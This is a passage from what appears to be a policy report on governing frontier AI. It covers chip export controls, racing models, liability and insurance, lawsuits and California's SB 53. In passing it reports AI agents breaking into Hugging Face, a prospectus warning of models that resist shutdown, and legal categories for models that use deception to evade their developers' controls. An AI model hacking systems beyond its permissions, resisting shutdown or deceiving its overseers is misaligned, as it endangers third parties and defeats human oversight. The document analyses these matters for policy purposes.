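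The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that BIS has authority for the whole rule, because the bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. The Associated Press reports that the House passed a bill to this effect, but it has not become law. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for chip sales to China and requiring the Commerce Department to track chips. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse. Presidential policy may also change again. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November that Nvidia could sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

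Each American restriction pushed some of the trade to redesigned chips, smugglers or foreign data centres. But smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support, and developers can lose access to rented chips when the rules change. The evidence suggests that Washington can make advanced chips scarcer and less reliable for Chinese developers but can't cut off the supply completely.

Even fully effective export controls would not reduce the world's supply of compute. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a bank's forecast that the November rules might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia expects no effect on total revenue because other customers are waiting for the same chips. Some of those customers will train frontier models. The controls therefore change which developers get chips, and reduce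 catastrophic risk only if the developers that get them are more careful than those that don't.

### What the lag can and can't show

If the controls had worked well, Chinese models should have fallen further behind. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that they had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models from any country trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Meta's American models led the open-weight field for part of that period. Both estimates predate most of the models released in 2026, so the gaps may have changed.

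Chinese developers' lag of several months is consistent with the controls having some effect. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. But American developers were already ahead before the controls began in October 2022, and they have spent far more. Beijing's refusal of H200s may also account for part of the gap. Published research and imitation of American models help Chinese developers catch up, which hides some of the harm the controls do them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first rule, so V3 is weak evidence of what a developer can do without good chips.

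*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. In the calibrated model, 81 per cent of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.3 months, while halving the spread of ideas lengthens it to 14.9 months. These figures come from assumptions, not measurements of China, but they show how a country could lose a lot of compute and still fall only slightly further behind.

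The lag between closed and open-weight models matters for misuse whatever its cause. If a closed model becomes able to help with a biological weapon, an open-weight model with the same ability may appear within months. Governments could use that time to improve DNA screening and prepare hospitals.

### Whether dearer compute makes developers safer

Restrictions and taxes on chips both raise the price of compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether a higher price would make competing developers more careful. In their model each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance improves its chance of winning the race, while safety reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Performance *p* and safety *s* follow these equations:

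p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute spent on performance and safety, and A and B are the developer's productivity. The exponents β and α describe how quickly extra compute improves performance and safety. θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it grows more capable, and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster.

When developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a price rise leads every developer to cut its spending on both safety and performance to a quarter of the previous level. If θ is 2, each developer's odds of avoiding disaster double, because the weaker systems are so much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by about 30 per cent, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of weaker systems.

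Nobody has measured θ for frontier models, so the model doesn't show whether governments should want compute to be expensive. Jensen and colleagues cite one finding that favours cheap compute: as language models get larger, their harmlessness improves about as fast as their helpfulness.

Export controls raise the price of compute for only some competitors. Jensen and colleagues plot a similar case, in which one developer's price stays fixed and the other's falls. Unless θ is low, safety at first gets worse as the second developer's compute becomes cheaper. It improves again once the discount is so large that the first developer can't compete, since the second can then be careful and still win. This suggests that making a rival's compute more expensive could help, but only if θ is high enough. They checked their claims numerically for many sets of values but did not prove them. The developers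 in their model also can't leave the race or replace chips with better algorithms, as DeepSeek partly did.

### Verifying a pause while compute grows

Unlike export controls, an agreement to pause needs the other country's consent. Gan mainly asks how long such an agreement could last if each side might cheat. In the scenario, both countries stop improving their models for 36 months but continue safety research, and their compute keeps doubling every six months. If the trailing country cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to overtake the leader's frozen models. If it complied for two years and then cheated, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have 16 times as much compute while the gap between the two countries' models would be the same.

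The other side has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that window. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw). Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for an open race and 3.2 for cheating without an answer from the other side. Cheating stops being worthwhile when

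m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Each country values mutual restraint 1.5 more than a race, and each unit of *m* costs 27, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.9 months, and the window shrinks below that at month 18.9. After that, the necessary inspections cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

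| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. When Gan uses the much higher risks of catastrophe in the underlying scenario, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also leaves out false alarms. Deterrence in this sense protects only weakly, because at the minimum inspection rate 68 per cent of attempts to cheat would still succeed. The direction of the result is more robust than the dates, since the window shrinks whenever the cheater's compute grows.

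That gives negotiators a reason to limit the growth of compute as well as the training of models. In Gan's model, the window would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, and chips are easier to count than research ideas. Existing export controls might also help by keeping the follower short of compute. A follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But the controls may make an agreement harder to reach. China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the November rule by promising countermeasures.

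### Power, surveillance and lost benefits

Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but warn that, among other dangers, it could concentrate power, because whoever allocates chips can decide who builds advanced AI. American policy gives this worry some support, since H200 sales became possible after a meeting between two presidents and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Sastry and colleagues would require procedural safeguards and regular reviews of which technologies the controls cover. Power would also stay concentrated if governments left compute alone, as a few chip makers and cloud companies already decide who gets scarce chips.

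Reporting by cloud companies could expose trade secrets and private data. Governments can reduce this risk by exempting small customers and asking only for customers' identities and total computing use, which providers already need for billing. Reporting under the November rule is mostly limited in this way, covering who owns a customer and how much computing power the customer uses. The risk grows if officials also ask what each customer is computing, as they would need to for workload classification.

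Restrictions on chips also hold back useful work. Sastry and colleagues would restrict only industrial quantities of chips, and only for risks serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. The new rule follows this advice only in part. WilmerHale considers its limit notably low, at less than half the limit the AI Diffusion Rule would have set for small orders exported without a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or content to users but has no similar exemption for medical research.

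Finally, the controls may undermine themselves. Chinese manufacturers have more reason to catch up when American chips are scarce, and once they do, Washington will have much less influence over who trains frontier models in China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributes China's few H200 orders to its efforts to build its own chips, though he thinks China is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

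## Competition, liability and insurance in the AI market

Chip controls affect which developers can race, but they don't change the incentives to hurry. A developer that releases a better model first can win customers, investors and staff. If the model causes a catastrophe, people outside the company will suffer most of the deaths and losses. Cigarette makers created the same externality, but a frontier developer could also be among the victims of its own product or a competitor's. Two mathematical models show why developers might hurry despite the risk to themselves.

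### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

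A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one when μ is small.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cost is an extra risk of disaster, ε, which matters only if the team wins, as it does one time in *n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

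se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but cutting corners on safety improves its chances just as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

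| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If all capabilities are public, a leader with a rival close behind also cuts safety. Reducing enmity (*e*) to 0.5 lowers the risk with five uninformed teams from 60 to 20 per cent.

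Adding teams can lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 8, going from two teams to five lowers it from 2.1 to 1.6 per cent, because only weak teams take chances in that case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The result on information concerns knowledge of how capable rivals are, which frontier developers already advertise. It does not cover knowledge of rivals' precautions, so it is a weak argument against laws that make developers disclose more. The model's other simplifications matter more. It has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release new systems every few months. It also leaves out the public, and its teams skimp on safety even though the only losses counted are their own.

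### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a longer race, from AI that can automate the engineering of new models to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. The danger grows with capability and shrinks as safety knowledge builds up, so going slower usually reduces the total risk. A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of every company. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

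A company will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough risk. Gan calls the required amount the hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

*N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan sets *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent a month. Under a common rule that slowed everyone equally, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25 per cent a month, because the companies would together count all the danger and none would lose ground to another.

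| Who sets the pace | Compute spent on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four competing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three competing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, with a common rule that adds at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
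| Three companies, with an unlimited common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three competing companies would behave as they do in that scenario. The figures are therefore not forecasts. Gan's contribution is to separate two causes of haste. Each company counts only a third of the danger its research adds (the externality), and the companies are competing for the prize.

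Liability acts on the externality, which is the danger that each company's research poses to the industry. If each company counted all the danger from its own research but still competed for the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under a common rule. The externality and the contest for the prize multiply each other's effects, so the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

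Safety work alone reduces the risk less in Gan's model. Requiring every company to spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety instead of 5 lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54 per cent, and part of the benefit is lost because the companies respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects little change in speed from the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies accepted voluntary controls and audits but no limit on pace.

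Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their capability findings at once, because each would get the others' discoveries and nobody could pull ahead. Armstrong and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite result using a model in which teams learn how strong their rivals are but don't get their discoveries. Real publication would also help foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out, and anyone planning an attack.

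### Slowing down together

In Gan's model, if one company slows down alone, the others slow down only partly, so the industry gains much less safety than it would under a common rule. People inside the companies have reached a similar view. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic suggested the world might benefit from slower development, provided that its peers worldwide agreed and somebody could enforce the agreement. Employees of AI companies argued for joint restraint in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

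The issue reached a wider public in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that chief executives of frontier companies then called for a slowdown. Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* also proposed coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries, neither of which Anthropic can achieve alone.

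These statements are good evidence of what insiders believe, but weaker evidence that they are right. A company that would rather not slow down may also find it convenient to believe that it can't do so alone. Anthropic later decided to delay its next training run by six weeks, which shows that a leading developer can slow down on its own, though perhaps not by much.

AI developers that agree with each other to hold back for safety reasons could violate antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between rivals to limit output without considering their benefits. Such agreements are hard to defend on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that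 low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it relied on the premise that competition itself was dangerous.

Developers' legal risk depends on what they agree to do. Each can legally slow down on its own, and they can legally lobby together for a law that slows everyone. Courts tend to weigh the benefits and harms of common technical standards, so a shared method for testing models is probably defensible. An agreement on release dates or on how much compute to spend on research would be much riskier, and Gan's common rule requires that kind of agreement. Congress could exempt such agreements, or a regulator could impose the limit itself.

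A broad exemption from competition law would be risky, because companies allowed to agree to delay a dangerous product might also agree to delay a safeguard. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case.

### Anthropic's prospectus and its investors

Investors could also slow a developer down, because they supply the money for chips. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave them a chance to react to an unusually frank account of the danger in the prospectus, which the company published on 26 October. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, its risk factors section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

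CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned in the filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown. Anthropic also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic said the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure.

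Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a long list is not strong evidence of caution. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing gives the public little information about the risks to anyone other than investors, and wants AI companies to write a second prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI improve its own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

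On 19 November investors still bought 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each, above the original range of $70 to $78, raising a record $81.3 billion for the company. Reports of its value differ mainly because the price moved during the day. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* gives about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $2 trillion at the opening and $1.75 trillion at the close, counting employees' stock options and restricted shares. The closing figure is the best to quote. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes doubts about the cost of data centres and whether AI would earn it back, but not about catastrophe.

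This is to be expected under limited liability, because shareholders can lose at most what they paid, whether a disaster costs $2 trillion or $20 trillion. Share prices are an especially poor guide to the risk of extinction, since nobody would be left to collect on a bet against the company.

The new shareholders also have little say over safety. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. This protects Anthropic's safety decisions from impatient investors, but it also makes it harder for worried investors to slow the company down.

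The day before Anthropic's listing, critics tried to change investors' minds. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It also accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its pledges, although the company had publicly withdrawn its promise to pause. Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement, urged people to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

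The statement had at least 80 prominent signatories that day and more than 1,000 by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who have each won their field's highest prize, but also the heads of other technology companies and a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic. Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent the next day while the wider market fell by more than 2 per cent, so if the statement put buyers off, the effect was too small to see.

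### When damages exceed the firm

Liability should work better than an appeal to investors' consciences, because developers who must pay for the harm they cause have a financial reason to prevent it. They also have reason to find the cheapest way to do so, and no official has to tell them how. Insurance can strengthen this incentive, because insurers charge risky clients more, inspect them and refuse to cover the worst. American boiler insurers sent out inspectors in the nineteenth century, and car insurers now pay for crash tests.

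Catastrophes weaken this mechanism, most obviously because a company can't pay more than it has. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses this. Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster. A precaution costing $5 billion a year would halve that chance. Its expected yearly benefit is 0.5 per cent of the damage a disaster would cause, but the developer's expected saving is only 0.5 per cent of what it would have to pay, which is at most $500 million.

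| Damage from the disaster | Yearly benefit to everyone | Yearly saving for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0.25 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $2 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $20 trillion | $100 billion | $0.5 billion |

For the smaller disasters, the precaution isn't worth $5 billion to anyone, and the developer is right not to buy it. For a $2 trillion disaster, it is worth twice its cost, but the developer still has no financial reason to buy it, because liability gives it the same incentive for every disaster that causes more than $100 billion in damage.

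Real developers are rich, but not on this scale. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand in October at $131 billion, and the listing added about $81 billion. American transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the combined $212 billion would cover about 16,000 deaths, fewer than in the catastrophes Buhl and colleagues have in mind. Anthropic has also promised its computing suppliers nearly $900 billion, and they would compete with the victims for its money. Its market value of $1.75 trillion would help little, because the shares would collapse after a disaster.

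The asset cap is a much smaller problem for catastrophes as SB 53 defines them, which start at $1 billion in damage. Large developers can pay that much, so liability can still deter them from causing catastrophes near that threshold. It is a weaker deterrent for a small company that publishes a dangerous open-weight model.

Causation is often hard to prove. If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the developer's lawyers will argue that the terrorist is to blame and could have used another model or a textbook. Loss of control leaves better evidence, since the developer's own records may show what its agents did. California law also bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI acted autonomously. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) mentions this rule in describing the November lawsuit. Even under this rule, victims still have to prove that the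 model caused their injury.

Insurers also have no past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion claim is one in 100, the fair premium is $1 billion. If it is one in 10,000, the fair premium is $10 million. An insurer could not tell from past claims which is closer. Insurers rely on losses being mostly independent, as house fires are, but a flaw in one popular model could harm thousands of policyholders on the same day. Athrappully, citing the complaint, reports that Anthropic said in a filing on 10 November that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

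### Proposed repairs

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes changes aimed at several of these weaknesses, including strict liability. Under the usual rule of negligence, victims must show that a developer failed to take reasonable care, which is hard when even experts don't know how to make a model safe. Strict liability would remove that requirement, but victims would still have to prove causation, and the asset cap would not rise. Critics worry that developers would hold back useful models because they would pay for all of the harm and collect only part of the benefit.

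Compulsory insurance raises the cap. In the example above, an insurer could cut its premium by 0.5 per cent of the cover if the developer took the precaution. The precaution costs $5 billion, so the discount would pay for it only if the cover were at least $1 trillion. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had about $700 billion of capital in 2024 for risks of every kind. An insurer owned by the developer would not help, because most of its money would be the developer's own and the cap would still apply.

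The American nuclear industry operates under a compromise, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and after a large accident all operators contribute to a common pool. The two layers now total about $16 billion, and the act limits the industry's liability beyond that. Pooling gives operators a reason to watch one another, which would be useful in AI. But five AI developers with $100 billion each could cover only $500 billion of a $2 trillion disaster, and taxpayers or victims would bear the rest.

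Weil proposes collecting for uninsurable disasters in advance, through punitive damages for smaller accidents. Suppose a type of failure causes 100 accidents of $100 million each for every $2 trillion catastrophe, and the developer could pay only $100 billion of the catastrophe's damages. Courts could divide the unpaid $1.9 trillion among the smaller accidents, adding $19 billion to the damages for each. The developer would then face the full expected cost while it still had money to pay some of it.

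That award would be 190 times the actual harm. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so Congress or the courts would have to find a way around that limit. A jury would also have to estimate how many small accidents to expect for each catastrophe, with no more data than insurers have, and some catastrophes may come without small accidents first.

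Other proposals give the insurers' role to other private bodies. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggest that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find the best methods. Such bodies can revise their standards faster than a legislature and don't need a history of losses to start work. California's SB 813 takes a related approach.

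The obvious objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the ratings proved far too generous. Governments could reduce this danger by assigning a regulator to each developer or by revoking the licences of lax regulators, but officials would need enough expertise to recognise which ones were lax. Some versions of the scheme would also protect certified developers from lawsuits, which would weaken the deterrent effect of liability in return for a certificate of uncertain quality.

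### The lawsuit to freeze frontier AI

If no court can award adequate damages after a catastrophe, potential victims might ask one to act beforehand. The advocacy groups Alliance for Secure AI, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and Heat Initiative did so on 12 November 2026, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, as CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports.

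The groups rely on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which forbids unfair business practices. They argue that the companies violate the state's policy of promoting safe frontier AI, create a public nuisance by endangering public health, and interfere with other people's computers. As evidence, they cite the summer's break-ins and the executives' warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes very badly.

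The plaintiffs want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* adds that the freeze would last long enough for safety measures to catch up. The statute they chose suits this aim because it lets private plaintiffs win injunctions but not damages.

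To sue, the groups must show that they have lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the health insurer Aetna, so the groups may meet this requirement. The remedy is a harder problem, because a judge would have to decide what "more capable" means, how to measure it and when safety has caught up, while legislators are debating the same questions. The companies will probably argue that a court shouldn't stop an entire line of research because of harm that may never happen. The break-ins weaken that argument somewhat, but they were far smaller than the catastrophes the groups fear.

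An injunction would also bind only these five companies. Developers in China and smaller American ones could carry on, so some of the dangerous work might move to them. Among the five, though, it would act much like Gan's common rule, without any agreement between competitors that might break antitrust law. The case was less than a month old in early December 2026.

State governments have brought similar claims, which don't face the same questions about who may sue. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes a motion by Florida to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The court had not ruled on it by mid-November. In October eight other states asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. These cases target a single developer,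 and OpenAI's spokesman told Florida that the company wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

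## Regulation and the case of California's frontier AI law

Legislators can decide in advance how careful a developer should be, whereas a judge in one of these lawsuits would have to decide after the event. California first tried in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of researchers for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify", which Wiener's second bill, SB 53, largely followed. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first state to pass a statute specifically about frontier AI safety.

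### What SB 53 requires

The act has two tiers of developer. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the act's threshold of 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with no revenue stays in the lighter tier, however much it spends on training.

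The main duty of a large developer, as a California State Assembly analysis puts it, is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them;
- decides whether its safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
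- uses outside evaluators;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- responds to critical safety incidents;
- manages the risks of its own internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

No official has to approve these answers. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Zhu found that companies' own accounts left out or blurred most material changes, which suggests that this duty is needed.

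Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, covering the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved in them. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

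These rules make a company's own promises legally binding, which gives it a reason to promise little. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve published frameworks a median score of 18 per cent in December 2025, a few weeks before the act took effect, so the promises California began enforcing were weak.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
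- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident presents an imminent threat, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

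The act also protects whistleblowers by barring developers from punishing an employee who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer on another team who finds a worrying test result must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law but not people who report dangers that break no law.

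Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, as BillTrack50 notes. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much every 26 minutes. For a serious first violation, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing. SB 53's penalty is too small to deter a large developer by itself, though penalties for several violations could add up. A listed company such as Anthropic may worry more about how its shareholders would react if a court found it had misled the public about catastrophic risk.

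Industry pressure helps explain the act's modest demands. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the act after lobbying by technology companies. Wiener might reply that his stronger bill was vetoed.

### What the first year showed

SB 53 is partly a way of gathering evidence. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of November 2026, explains that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The act is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose what they know, so that later laws can be better informed.

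After a year, outsiders can't tell how well this is working. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) exempts incident reports, internal risk assessments and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incidents, but only from 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it also means nobody outside government knows how many incidents they reported in 2026.

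*Trust but Verify* calls the act a critical first step and says California still needs more capacity to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to recursive self-improvement. Officials also have to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports to deal with first. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. SB 53's first year is therefore better evidence that other states will copy the law than that it makes models safer.

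The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in the reporting duty. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no deaths or injuries followed, so the act required a report only if the agents' conduct fitted the narrow category for deception, which was debatable. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom asked officials to consider a wider definition that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He wanted it to cover the recent incidents, which suggests he doubted that the existing definition did.

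Attorney General Rob Bonta used older laws to sue OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and counts 80 known incidents. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the suit seeks $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each incident as one violation, the total would be $200,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could also order OpenAI to change its practices, which would matter far more to the company than either sum.

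### Europe, New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, whereas the European Union gives its regulator much stronger powers.

| | SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million for most duties | The same two figures | Presumed above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission |
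| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Outside check | No compulsory audit | A new state office, but no compulsory audit | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
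| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the largest European fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

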